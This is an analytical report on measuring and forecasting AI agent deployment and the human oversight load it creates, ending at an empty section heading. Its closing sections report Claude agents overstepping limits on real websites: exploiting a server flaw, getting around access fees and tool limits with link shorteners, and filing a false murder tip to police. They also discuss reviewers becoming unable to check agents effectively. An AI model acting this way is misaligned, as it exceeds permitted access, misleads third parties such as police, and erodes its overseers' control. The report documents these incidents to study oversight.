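Agents can also be more active during office hours without anyone starting them. One that processes invoices will be busiest when suppliers send them, which is mostly on weekdays. Weekday activity also doesn't show whether anyone supervises the agents, because a job that an engineer starts on Tuesday and never checks adds to the weekday total just as a checked job does.

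The fall over the year is harder to explain than the level. If staff's own use followed the pattern of card payments and autonomous use was even across the week, the autonomous share would have dropped from about 42 percent to zero in nine months. That seems very unlikely, since agents were spreading at the time. The mix of firms or uses probably changed. For example, companies with ordinary working weeks may have caught up with startups whose engineers work weekends.

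The sample is also narrow. Ramp takes its token data from customers of its AI cost-tracking product, which it developed with more than 1,300 businesses (Bacudo, 2026, *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*). Ramp notes that these data don't represent all AI spending by its customers. Firms that need such a tool presumably have large AI bills, so one might expect more autonomous use among them than at other firms. This makes the low Sunday share more striking.

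### What Anthropic's accounts add

A seller's accounts cover all its customers, including those that don't use corporate cards. Anthropic's accounts became public on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement a US company files before it first sells shares to the public. Anthropic amended the filing on November 2 to add results up to September, and Sacra's profile draws on the amended version.

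Anthropic's revenue was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 13 times as much as in the same months of 2025. A small group of customers supplied most of it:

| Customers, 12 months to September 30, 2026 | Number | Share of revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least $100,000 each | More than 11,900 | 74% | About $2.2 million |
| All others | About 40 million | 26% | About $230 |

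The averages are calculated from the totals. An average of $230 a year is $19 a month, close to the $20 price of an individual Claude plan, so most of the 40 million are probably people rather than organizations. The filing does not give the number of business customers. The 11,900 are presumably nearly all businesses, but they may not have agents. A company could reach $100,000 a year by buying about 420 standard team seats and using them only for chat.

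Anthropic's revenue is highly concentrated. Its top five customers supplied about 25 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, averaging about $1.7 billion each. 程 (2026) reported in *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, that two unnamed customers each supplied 12 percent in 2025. No single customer exceeded 10 percent in the first nine months of 2026, so Anthropic has become less dependent on any one buyer.

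Some investors guessed that the two were Cursor and GitHub Copilot, coding tools that offer Claude to their own users, though no one has confirmed it. If that is right, one "customer" in the accounts represented many thousands of developers and their employers. A large consultancy that gives Claude to hundreds of thousands of employees also counts as one customer. The customer count can therefore be far lower than the number of organizations using the model. It can also be far higher, because it includes individuals.

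Usage-based charges made up 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue and subscriptions 21 percent. These figures don't separate agents from chat, because usage-based revenue includes chatbots that other companies build on Claude, and subscriptions include the coding agent Claude Code. But agents make many model calls for each job, so the large share of usage-based revenue is consistent with heavy use of agents.

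### Why revenue does not count deployers

Anthropic's revenue has grown partly because its customers each spend much more. Sacra puts the company's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, which on the usual definition means that customers from a year earlier now spend nine times as much as they did then. If that ratio applied to the whole business, those customers would account for about two-thirds of the thirteenfold growth in revenue.

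A mistake can also raise spending without adding deployers. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a consultant's story that one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month. The story is second-hand and hard to check, but if it is true, that bill equaled about an eighth of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

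Falling prices hold down AI providers' revenue even as use grows. In the four weeks to October 23, 2026, the number of tokens in Ramp's sample rose 37.1 percent, but token spending rose only 8.9 percent because the average price fell by about a fifth. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. A company could therefore double the work it gives to agents without spending more.

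Revenue also doesn't show that use will last. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's large customers can mostly cut their spending whenever they like. An expensive trial that ends after three months looks the same in revenue figures, while it is running, as a permanent deployment.

Payments to a wider range of AI sellers have the same limitation. *Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) tracks nearly 20,000 AI businesses that take payments through Stripe. Their combined revenue rose 103 percent in the year to November 8, 2026, but the median index rose only 41 percent, so larger sellers seem to be growing faster than the typical one. The index measures how well AI companies are doing, and the same added spending raises it equally whether it comes from 100 new customers or one existing customer.

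### How job advertisements become a measure of AI use

Job advertisements are public, so researchers can use them to learn something about firms that keep their payments and usage logs private. The data company Lightcast collects advertisements from job boards and employers' websites, and the job site Indeed analyzes its own listings. Researchers search the text for terms such as "machine learning", or train a classifier to recognize relevant advertisements, and then calculate the share of advertisements or employers that match.

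Economists used job advertisements to estimate firms' AI adoption well before ChatGPT. This made sense at the time because companies had to build most of the AI they used. A bank that wanted a model to detect fraud needed data scientists, and it usually had to advertise for them. Today the same bank can give its programmers a coding agent by buying a subscription, so the link between hiring and adoption is weaker.

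Searching job advertisements for AI agents is also harder than searching them for machine learning. The word "agent" matches advertisements for insurance agents, travel agents and estate agents. "Agentic" avoids these but misses an advertisement that asks only for experience with Claude Code. Lists of product names need constant updating. A classifier can use context, but one trained on advertisements from 2024 may not recognize products released later.

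Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review, finds that demand for AI skills is rising across sectors. Those skills range from building credit-scoring models to writing prompts for a chatbot, so the growth is evidence about AI in general rather than about agents specifically.

### Building, using and supervising agents

An advertisement that mentions agents may describe very different work, and only some of it implies that the employer has deployed one.

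| Work in the advertisement | Hypothetical example | Evidence that the employer has deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Building agents | A software company seeks an engineer to design customer service agents | Weak: the agents may be for sale to others, or not exist yet |
| Using agents | A retailer seeks a programmer who will give routine changes to its coding agent | Fairly strong, if the agent is part of the daily work |
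| Supervising a live agent | A shop seeks a clerk to review refunds that its agent passes on | Strong: there is already work to review |
| Writing rules for agents | A bank seeks a manager to draft its policy on agents | Weak: the policy may come before any deployment |

Advertisements for builders are probably the easiest to find, because they name technical tools, but they are also the most misleading. Suppose a search finds 1,000 advertisements that mention agents. Ten software vendors and consultancies placed 700 of them, all for builders, and 300 other firms placed one each. Counting advertisements would make agents look like a specialty of the technology industry, even though 300 of the 310 firms are outside it. The best measure of deployment would exclude advertisements for builders and count the employers whose advertisements describe using or reviewing an agent that already works.

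### How advertisements mislead

Firms that buy agents often have no reason to advertise a job. A shop that uses an agent for refunds, for example, can ask an existing clerk to handle the difficult cases, and its deployment then doesn't appear in any job data. Small firms are especially likely to do this, so job advertisements probably understate their use of agents more than they understate large firms' use.

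Job advertisements can also overstate how far agents are deployed. An employer may add the fashionable phrase "experience with AI agents" to attract ambitious applicants, or a recruiter may copy it from a competitor's advertisement. One vacancy may also appear on several sites, and an employer may leave it up with no intention of filling it soon. Data companies try to remove duplicates, but an advertisement for a job the employer doesn't intend to fill soon looks the same as any other.

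The share of job advertisements that mention AI agents can rise even if companies' interest in agents doesn't. If 1,000 of 100,000 advertisements mention agents, the share is 1.0 percent. If a weak economy cuts the total to 80,000 and 1,000 still mention agents, the share rises to 1.25 percent.

Successful agents can also reduce hiring. A support department whose agent settles most refunds may stop advertising for clerks, and so disappear from job-advertisement data just as its use of agents becomes serious. Spending data so far doesn't suggest that this is typical of whole companies. Kharazian (2026), in *Does AI eliminate jobs?*, combined Ramp's payment records with workforce records from Revelio Labs for more than 21,000 US firms. Employment grew by about 10 percent at firms that adopted AI, and entry-level hiring also rose. Growing firms may be more willing to buy AI, so the link doesn't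 show that AI caused the hiring. A firm's total employment can also grow after it stops hiring support clerks, if it takes on enough salespeople.

Some replacement of workers by AI would not show up in job advertisements. Kharazian's *AI's first substitution* describes how Ramp's research also found firms replacing freelancers with AI tools. A company that used to pay a freelance writer for each article may never have advertised a job, so no vacancy disappears when it pays for Claude instead.

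Kharazian's study used employment records rather than job advertisements, but its design suggests a way to check the advertisements. Researchers could match firms' advertisements to their payments to see whether employers seeking people to use or review agents also have large token bills. This would show how many of those employers run agents, and how many heavy users never advertise such jobs.

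## How well do these data predict future deployment?

American firms have recently predicted their own use of AI six months ahead to within a few percentage points. Predictions about agents have been less accurate, in the cases where they can be checked. Longer-term forecasts depend mostly on which data series the forecaster extends and how many organizations the forecaster assumes will eventually use the technology, a number that can't yet be determined from the data.

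### Firms' expectations for AI in general

The Census Bureau's business survey also asks firms whether they expect to use AI within the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares these expectations with actual use six months later. At first, AI spread more slowly than firms had expected. It then briefly spread faster than expected, and more recently has spread at close to the expected rate.

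The news site TechInformed gives some of the paper's figures. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by only 14 percent. Only about 4 percent of firms used AI at the time, so the expected rise was about one percentage point and the actual rise was about half a point. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. A forecast of no change over that period would have been three or four points too low, so firms' expectations contained useful information.

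The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use* found that firms' predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, but accuracy varied greatly between industries. In November 2025, EIG found that firms in professional services and finance expected AI use to rise by about 3 points, compared with 5 or 6 in manufacturing, wholesale trade and education. AI use in professional services and finance then grew faster than those firms had expected.

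EIG points out that the expectations also rose ahead of one turning point, starting in August 2024, about six months before actual use began growing faster. Allen's note for the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9 percent of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that the adoption rate at the end of June was in line with that.

The most recent expectations seem to have been too low. In U.S. Census Bureau surveys from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026, 20 to 23 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months. By early November, 25.0 percent were using it. Even if the May figure was 23 percent, the expected rise was about three points, and the actual rise was about five.

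Accurate totals can hide mistakes by individual firms. If three firms in a hundred abandon their plans and three others start using AI unexpectedly, the forecast for the whole group is still right. The record is also short, because the question wording changed in November 2025 and earlier expectations can't be compared with later use. It also covers AI of every kind, since the survey has no equivalent question about agents.

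### Plans to deploy agents

The research firm Gartner surveys technology executives about agents every year, so readers can compare one year's plans with the next year's deployments. Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,501 chief information officers and other technology executives in May and June 2025. Only 17 percent of their organizations had deployed agents, according to Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals*. Another 42 percent planned to deploy them within 12 months and 22 percent in the year after that, according to *5 hard truths from the first-ever Agentic AI Hype Cycle* by the software vendor Tray.ai.

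If everyone had kept to these plans, 59 percent would have had agents by mid-2026. Gartner's *CIO Planning for 2027* (2026) reports that 37 percent had them in the next survey. Deployment more than doubled, but it rose by only 20 of the planned 42 percentage points.

The executives in the second survey were not all the same people as in the first, and some may have become stricter about what counts as an agent. Still, halving the share who say they plan to deploy agents seems a sensible first correction. In the second survey, 34 percent planned to do so within the next 12 months. If they all follow through, 71 percent will have deployed agents by mid-2027. If plans fall short by as much as they did the previous year, the figure will be about 53 percent.

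Wording can matter more than the shortfall. Gartner (2025) also surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025, at organizations with at least 250 employees. It found that 75 percent were piloting, deploying or had already deployed "some form of AI agents", but only 15 percent were even considering fully autonomous ones. A prediction that most large companies would be "adopting agents" by that summer could be judged right using the 75 percent figure, or wrong using the 17 percent figure from the same two months.

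### A forecast that nobody can score

In August 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that the share of enterprise applications (software that companies use for work such as accounting and customer service) with task-specific AI agents would rise from what it estimated was less than 5 percent to 40 percent by the end of 2026. No one can judge the outcome from public data.

To check Gartner's prediction, someone would need a list of applications and a test for whether each contains an agent, and Gartner's announcement includes neither. Further down, the announcement also gives the prediction as "up to 40%", which even 10% would satisfy. Gartner warns of "agentwashing", the mistake of calling simple AI assistants agents, so counting the products that suppliers advertise as containing agents would give too high a figure. A fair check would use a list chosen in advance, such as the 200 best-selling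 applications, and test each one on a task that needs several steps.

Even a correct prediction of how many applications will include agents would not show how many organizations had deployed them. If a supplier adds a refund agent to its help-desk software, that software counts from that day, even if no shop turns the agent on.

Two months earlier, Gartner had predicted what sounded like much slower adoption, with 33 percent of enterprise applications including "agentic AI" by 2028 (Cyprus Mail, 2025). Either Gartner brought its forecast forward by about two years in those two months, or it meant different things by "agentic AI" and "task-specific agents." The same report includes a prediction that agentic AI will make at least 15 percent of day-to-day work decisions by 2028. That prediction will probably never be checked either, because nobody counts the decisions people make at work.

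### Three doubling times

Growth rates are another way to forecast, but the choice of series largely determines the answer. If something grows by a factor of *g* in *m* months, and the growth is steady, its doubling time is

*m* × ln 2 / ln *g*

| Series | Growth | Doubling time | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly Codex users | Fivefold in five months, January to June 2026 | 2.2 months | Users of one agent product |
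| Output tokens from ChatGPT Enterprise customers | Sevenfold in nine months, June 2025 to March 2026 | 3.2 months | Text, mostly from chat |
| US firms using AI | From 18 to about 25 percent in roughly a year | 25 months | Firms using AI of any kind |

The first two series measure users and volume, which can keep growing inside a firm long after the firm has been included in the third. Only the first concerns an agent product. Chatterji and colleagues found that volume among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers rose fourfold, doubling every four and a half months, while the number of firms in that group did not grow.

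Part of Codex's growth came from one-time steps OpenAI took to make it available to more people. Johnston and colleagues note that the first version worked only through a command line, where users type instructions as text. OpenAI later released apps for Mac and Windows and opened Codex to people on its free plan.

Growth this fast cannot continue for long. In June 2026, 17.3 percent of active users in organizations used Codex. If that share doubled every 2.2 months, it would pass 100 percent in less than six months.

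The slowest-growing series is easy to misread because the Census question has had two wordings. Poleg, in *Firms using AI*, charts them separately. Joining them, from 10 percent of firms in September 2025 to 25 percent in early November 2026, would give a doubling time of under 11 months instead of 25.

Surveys that count organizations with agents fall between these extremes. In Gartner's surveys, the share with agents rose from 17 to 37 percent in about a year, which implies a doubling time of about 11 months. In McKinsey's, the share of large organizations scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 percent, which implies a doubling time of about 21 months.

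### The S-shaped curve

No share can keep doubling. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first because few people have seen them work, then quickly, then slowly again as the remaining holdouts have less use for them. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

*p*(*t*) = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *p* is the share using the technology at time *t*, *K* is the ceiling that share approaches, *r* sets how fast it rises, and *t*₀ is the date when the share reaches half the ceiling and the curve is steepest.

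The share of US firms using AI gives two points, 18 percent at the end of 2025 and 25 percent about a year later. Two points are enough to find *r* and *t*₀, but only after someone has chosen *K*. The formula implies that ln(*p* / (*K* − *p*)) rises by *r* each year, so

- With a ceiling of 100 percent: *r* = ln(25/75) − ln(18/82) = 0.42
- With a ceiling of 50 percent: *r* = ln(25/25) − ln(18/32) = 0.58

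Both curves pass exactly through the two points, then separate:

| Years after the 25 percent point | Ceiling of 100% | Ceiling of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6% | 32.0% |
| 2 | 43.5% | 38.0% |
| 5 | 72.9% | 47.3% |

The first curve reaches 40 percent after about 1.7 more years, in the summer of 2028, and the second after about 2.4, in the spring of 2029. Only the first curve ever passes 50 percent.

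After another year, the curves would still be only 1.6 points apart. The Census rate has moved by 1.4 points between two consecutive surveys simply because different firms answered, so one more year of data would barely help to choose between the curves. Small errors in the starting point also matter, since using the November 2025 rate of 17.3 percent instead of 18 shortens the 1.7 years to 1.5.

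Nobody knows the right ceiling for adoption. Two in five Canadian businesses told Statistics Canada that AI was not relevant to them, which suggests a low one. But those businesses could change their minds, and suppliers may build AI into software they already use. The ceiling may rise while the curve is approaching it, but the formula assumes a fixed ceiling.

The ceiling on adoption can be detected sooner when a technology spreads faster. Fitting the same two curves to Gartner's figures for agents, 17 and 37 percent, gives 63 percent after another year if the ceiling is 100 percent and 47 percent if it is 50 percent. Gartner's next survey could distinguish between these two forecasts, at least for the kind of organization that answers it.

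### What might move first

A leading indicator usually changes before the series a forecaster wants to predict. The Census question about expectations has some record of doing this for AI in general, but the candidate indicators for agents have much less of a record.

Software teams adopted agents first, but they are a doubtful guide to deployment elsewhere because software has advantages that other work may lack. Johnston and colleagues suggest that software suits agents because it is digital, splits into separate subtasks and produces results that people can verify. A programmer can test an agent's code, for example, but a shop has no similar test for whether a refund was fair.

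New software projects may show where older ones are heading. In April 2026, Robbes and colleagues found traces of agents in 72 to 76 percent of new GitHub projects and 26 to 33 percent of established ones, though their selection rules probably exaggerate the difference. If new projects with a rate of 74 percent replaced a tenth of the established ones each year, and the rest stayed at 30 percent, this turnover alone would raise the overall rate by only 4.4 points a year. The measured rate for established projects rose by about ten points in five months, so most of the change is coming from existing projects adopting agents.

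Job advertisements could give early warning of deployment when a firm has to hire people before it can deploy agents. A bank advertising for engineers to build agents for its own use may be a year away from using one in live work. Before relying on such advertisements, a forecaster would need to know how long firms usually take to deploy agents after posting them.

### Will other organizations follow OpenAI?

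Johnston and colleagues found that outside organizations in June 2026 looked quite similar to OpenAI in the second half of 2025. This suggests a simple forecast in which other organizations follow OpenAI's staff six months to a year later.

The forecast is at least plausible for engineers. By March 2026, Codex accounted for more than 90 percent of the average OpenAI engineer's usage. With the same lag of six to twelve months, the average engineer elsewhere would pass 90 percent between September 2026 and March 2027. Codex's share of that engineer's usage was 26.8 percent in June, about five times its level at the start of the year. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100 percent, reaches 90 percent in mid-March 2027, at the late end of the range. With a lower ceiling, the curve would reach 90 percent later or never.

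For lawyers, the lag idea requires a much larger increase. Codex's share in OpenAI's legal and recruiting departments reached roughly 75 percent around the beginning of May 2026. For the average legal user outside OpenAI, the share was 1.9 percent in June and would have to rise about fortyfold by May 2027 to reach the same level.

There are good reasons to doubt that these data predict future deployment. The jump in use among OpenAI's legal and recruiting staff coincided with the company's internal push to adopt Codex, which they could use without limits. A law firm has to pay for each user, protect its clients' files and persuade partners who may be happy with the way they already work.

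In a related argument, Johnston and colleagues say that adoption depends on more than what the model can do, because use differs even where the same model is available. Access to files, managers' expectations, skills and ways of reviewing work must also matter, and an organization doesn't acquire these simply by waiting a year.

The heaviest Codex users outside OpenAI were not catching up with those inside it. Daily running time for OpenAI users at the 99th percentile, who use Codex more than 99 percent of their colleagues do, rose by nearly 88 percent between early April and June 2026. For organizational users at the same percentile, it rose by roughly 25 percent during the study.

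Other employers could still put pressure on their staff and pay for training, as OpenAI did. Whether many will depends on management decisions, which can't be predicted from usage records.

### The case for slow diffusion

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks, and much of the work in organizations is open-ended.

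The standard historical parallel is electric power. As Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee, American factories began to switch in the 1890s, electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and the transition lasted into the 1940s. The economic historian Paul David attributed the delay to how factories used electricity. At first, many only replaced one large steam engine with one large electric motor. The bigger gains came later, when they used many small motors and could arrange the machines to suit the work, but this required redesigning the plant. A shop that gives its refund agent the old claim form and chain of approvals may be making the same limited change as those factories did at first.

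Current surveys also suggest that organizations are slow to extend AI beyond its first uses. Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at organizations with revenue of at least $50 million and found that only 22 percent of organizations had scaled AI across several business units or adopted an "AI-first approach". In Gartner's survey of technology executives, just 13 percent reported significant value from AI tools so far. If most executives share this view, many of their planned deployments may have trouble getting funding.

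Forecasters also separate progress in AI from its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports the views of five groups, including economists, employees of AI companies and people with strong forecasting records. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual economic growth of only 2.5 percent, compared with 2.0 percent in typical official and private forecasts. These are opinions, and growth could be modest even if organizations deployed many agents, provided each saved little money.

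### The case for fast diffusion

The main reply to the comparison with electricity is that organizations can use agents without rebuilding a factory. Johnston and colleagues accept the comparison but point out that workers and organizations can try new ways of working with agents at relatively low cost. For example, a shop can test its refund agent on last month's claims and change the agent's instructions that afternoon.

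Usage records give this argument some support. The share of active Codex users who used skills (stored instructions) rose from 5.4 percent on March 1, 2026, to 26.6 percent on June 11, so people were changing how they used the agent as well as signing up for it. Deployment doubled in Gartner's surveys, which suggests that organizations can move quickly too, even if more slowly than they plan.

The logistic formula allows a rough comparison with earlier technologies, based on historical figures that EIG collected. Each value of *r* below assumes a ceiling of 100 percent.

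| Technology | Change in share | *r* per year |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, share of US manufacturing horsepower | 9 to 53 percent, 1909 to 1929 | 0.12 |
| Computers at work, share of employed US adults | 24.6 to 49.8 percent, 1984 to 1997 | 0.09 |
| Social media, share of adults | 5 to about 40 percent, 2005 to 2010 | 0.51 |
| AI of any kind, share of US firms | 18 to 25 percent, about one year to November 2026 | 0.42 |

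By this measure, AI is spreading among firms more than three times as fast as electricity or office computers did, and nearly as fast as social media spread among the public. But the comparison favors AI, because the electricity series measures the share of factory power that came from electricity, while a firm counts as using AI if one employee drafts emails with it. The share of a firm's work that agents do would be a fairer equivalent, but nobody has measured it.

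Both sides could be right, because they rely on different quantities. The number of firms using AI is growing at a moderate pace, while a minority of people inside some firms are handing much more work to it. The dispute is about whether this heavier use will spread to other staff. If cost and access are holding those people back, cheaper and better products could bring them in within months. If their employers must first reorganize the work, it could take years. Studying the legal departments at other organizations in OpenAI's records would be a good way to find out, since they have had access to the same product as OpenAI's own lawyers but had hardly used it by June 2026.

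## When will supervising agents outgrow the people available?

No published data show when supervising agents will take more time than people have. In a typical firm that uses agents, each user probably spends a few minutes a day checking them at present. Supervision will outgrow the people available sooner if existing users give agents more work than if more people start using agents. In AI companies, agents already act far too often for people to check every action.

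### The oversight load

An organization's oversight load is the staff time it needs to check agents' actions in a given period:

oversight load = agent users × actions per user × share of actions checked × minutes per check

The organization runs short of people when supervising agents takes more hours than suitable staff can spare. Published sources offer only weak evidence on three of the four factors and none on the fourth.

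| Factor | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Agent users | Codex records: 17.3 percent of active users in organizations | Covers one company's products and not whole workforces |
| Actions per user | Claude Code records: about 40 actions in a typical session | No daily figure per user |
| Share of actions checked | Anthropic's API records: a person involved in at most 73 percent of tool calls | Involvement may not include checking |
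| Minutes per check | None | Nobody measures it |

For agents that run without a person starting them, a firm would need to use the total number of actions instead of the first two factors.

### A firm of 1,000 people

A hypothetical firm has 1,000 employees, 170 of whom use agents. That 17% share comes from the Codex figure and is probably too high for a whole workforce, since many employees use no AI at all. If each user's agents make 200 tool calls a day, about as many as in five typical Claude Code sessions, the firm's agents make 34,000 calls a day. The times per check below are guesses.

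- Checking 73 percent of calls for five seconds each: 34,000 × 0.73 × 5 / 3,600 = about 34 hours a day
- Checking only the 0.8 percent of calls that are irreversible, for two minutes each: 34,000 × 0.008 × 2 / 60 = about 9 hours a day

Divided among the 170 users, that is 12 minutes or 3 minutes each, which most people could fit into a working day.

If the number of calls grew fivefold, the totals would rise to about 172 and 45 hours. Whether the firm could cope would depend on where the growth came from. The table assumes that people check their own agents and can spare an hour a day for it.

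| | Today | Five times as many users | Five times as many calls per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 170 | 850 | 170 |
| Hours available | 170 | 850 | 170 |
| Hours needed to check 73 percent of calls | 34 | 172 | 172 |
| Minutes per user | 12 | 12 | 61 |
| Hours needed to check irreversible calls only | 9 | 45 | 45 |
| Minutes per user | 3 | 3 | 16 |

New users bring their own time for checking, so adding users doesn't change the load per person. But if the same people delegate five times as much, checking under the 73 percent policy takes slightly more time than they have.

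This result depends on letting people check their own agents, which may be unwise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends that nobody who benefits from an agent's output be responsible for approving it. A programmer who wants to finish a job by Friday has a reason to approve whatever the agent proposes. But if the firm relied on five dedicated reviewers, each checking for six hours a day, they would provide only 30 of the 34 hours it already needs. After fivefold growth of either kind, it would need 29 reviewers.

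### Which assumptions matter most

Doubling any factor doubles the load, so the factors that matter most are those that could differ most from their assumed values. The number of users can rise at most sixfold, because the firm has only 1,000 employees, but the share of calls checked could be anywhere from 0.8 to 100 percent, a 125-fold range.

The time per check is almost as uncertain. Five seconds is barely enough to read a command, and too short to work out what it would do. If the firm checked every call for two minutes, it would need 1,133 hours a day, or nearly seven hours from each user. But even two minutes may be too little for an irreversible action. A clerk who has to read a customer's file before approving a refund might need ten, which would raise the 9 hours to 45 even if the use of agents didn't grow.

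The time needed also depends on what people check. Many developers review the finished work instead of each action. If each of the five daily sessions produces one job, and reviewing a job takes ten minutes, the firm needs 142 hours of review a day, about four times as many as the five-second checks require. Reviewers probably find more mistakes this way, but some of them will have taken effect before anyone looks.

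### Why the date depends on the source

Employers may have years to prepare if deployment is measured by the share of firms using AI, but only months if it is measured by volume of use. At the recent pace, the share of US firms using AI doubles in about two years. Weekly Codex users grew fivefold in five months, and output tokens among existing ChatGPT Enterprise customers would grow fivefold in about ten months at their recent rate. In McKinsey's 2026 poll, 40 percent of respondents from large organizations reported scaling agents, which suggests that many large firms already need people to supervise agents.

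None of these series measures the oversight load. A count of firms misses growth within them, and output tokens can rise without adding any actions to check. The number of Codex users is growing fastest of the three, but each new user can also check some of the work. The poll shows that agents have spread within large companies, but it gives little evidence about whether anyone there is struggling to supervise them.

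The most useful data would track agent actions per user over time in firms that already have agents, along with the share of those actions that people check, but no one publishes this. The nearest evidence comes from Johnston and colleagues, who found that more than 10 percent of Codex users run at least three agents at once at some point each week. If a user had three agents that each made 200 calls a day, and spent five seconds checking each of 73 percent of those calls, the checks would take 37 minutes a day, compared with 12 minutes for one agent.

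### Averages hide the heaviest users

A national average can hide shortages at individual organizations. In a group of 100 firms like the one above, three might each need 172 hours of checking a day and have 170 available, while the other 97 have no agents. The average load would be about five hours a day per firm, which would not reveal the shortage at those three.

AI developers are the clearest case of concentrated use. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026, describes figures Anthropic published about its own offices. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from 1 percent in March, and collaborated with people on more than 90 percent. Claude did not work fully autonomously on any of the work the company measured. About 30,000 agents ran on the company's main internal platform at any one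 time.

People could not check so much activity one action at a time. The agents' actions led to more than a billion screening decisions that month. Spending five seconds on each would take about 1.4 million hours, or some 8,700 people working full time for the month. Instead, software screens every action before it takes effect. It blocked about one in 47,000, which is roughly 21,000 in the month, or about 690 a day. Four people could review those blocked actions at two minutes each, a total of 23 hours of work a day.

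The actions that the software allows are the harder problem. If it wrongly allowed one harmful action in every million, about 1,000 harmful actions would have gone through in August. Nobody outside Anthropic can estimate the real rate. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how well they oversee agents' actions, and promises that Anthropic will let outside evaluators into the company to verify its figures.

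In the Census Bureau's survey, a company like this counts as just one firm that uses AI. Weighting the rate by employment barely helps, because AI developers employ few people relative to the number of agents they run.

### A false tip that went unnoticed for 72 days

Agents can act harmfully and go undetected for a long time, well before most organizations use them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases of Claude taking unintended actions on real websites. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

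The best-documented case began on July 18, 2026. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in a form there, indicating that it might have information about a murder.

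The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7. The police had not known about the tip because the site had marked it as spam, so it never reached the staff who assess such reports. The department called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". Anthropic shut down the testing process responsible, added a validation step for future tests, and suspended Claude's internet access in all internal testing.

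The incident did little harm, and it happened in a test, not a customer's deployment. But it happened at a company that knows its own models unusually well, and a spam filter stopped the tip before anyone realized where it came from. An agent making 200 tool calls a day would make 14,400 in 72 days.

### How much can a reviewer check?

The formula counts hours of checking, but an hour can catch many mistakes or almost none. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents become too fast and too numerous for the people overseeing them to keep up. Reviewers come to trust the output and stop forming their own view of the task. Repeated approval requests wear them down until they approve by reflex, and eventually they may lose the skills to judge the work. The paper warns that this can go on for a long time before anything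 visibly fails.

Sending reviewers more actions can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which every request uses up some of the reviewer's attention, so that the safest policy sends the reviewer only some of the actions. A simple hypothetical case shows why. An agent takes 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the firm can choose between two policies:

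| | Send selected actions | Send everything |
|---|---|---|
| Actions sent to the reviewer | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmful actions among them | 8 | 10 |
| Time per check | 2 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Total time | 100 minutes | 83 minutes |
| Share of harmful actions the reviewer catches | 75 percent | 30 percent |
| Harmful actions stopped | 6 | 3 |

The reviewer spends about as long under either policy but stops twice as many harmful actions when the software selects what to send. This advantage depends on how well the software selects. If it had picked out only three of the ten harmful actions, the reviewer would have stopped about two, fewer than if they had reviewed every action.

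*Oversight Has a Capacity* doesn't test its model on people, so the size of the effect in real offices is unknown. The best human evidence is Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, whose refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17 percent to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. In the hypothetical firm, each user would face 146 requests a day under the 73 percent policy. If those came in one session and users tired at the same rate as the testers, they would check most of the requests after their refusal rate had fallen to about 5 percent. But nobody has shown how reviewers perform over weeks of ordinary work.

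Employers could look for signs of fatigue in their own records. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while approval rates stay the same, and for review times that don't rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. To spot either sign, firms would have to record how long each review takes, which would also supply the missing factor in the formula. However, a short review isn't always careless, since people get faster at familiar work.

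The same paper proposes that reviewers work in shifts so they can rest, and rotate between tasks with and without AI. It also recommends regular practice without AI to preserve the skills they need for checking. These measures would probably improve the checks, but they make the staffing problem worse. If each of the firm's five reviewers spent one of their six hours practising, the firm would have 25 hours for checking instead of 30.

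### What could lighten the load

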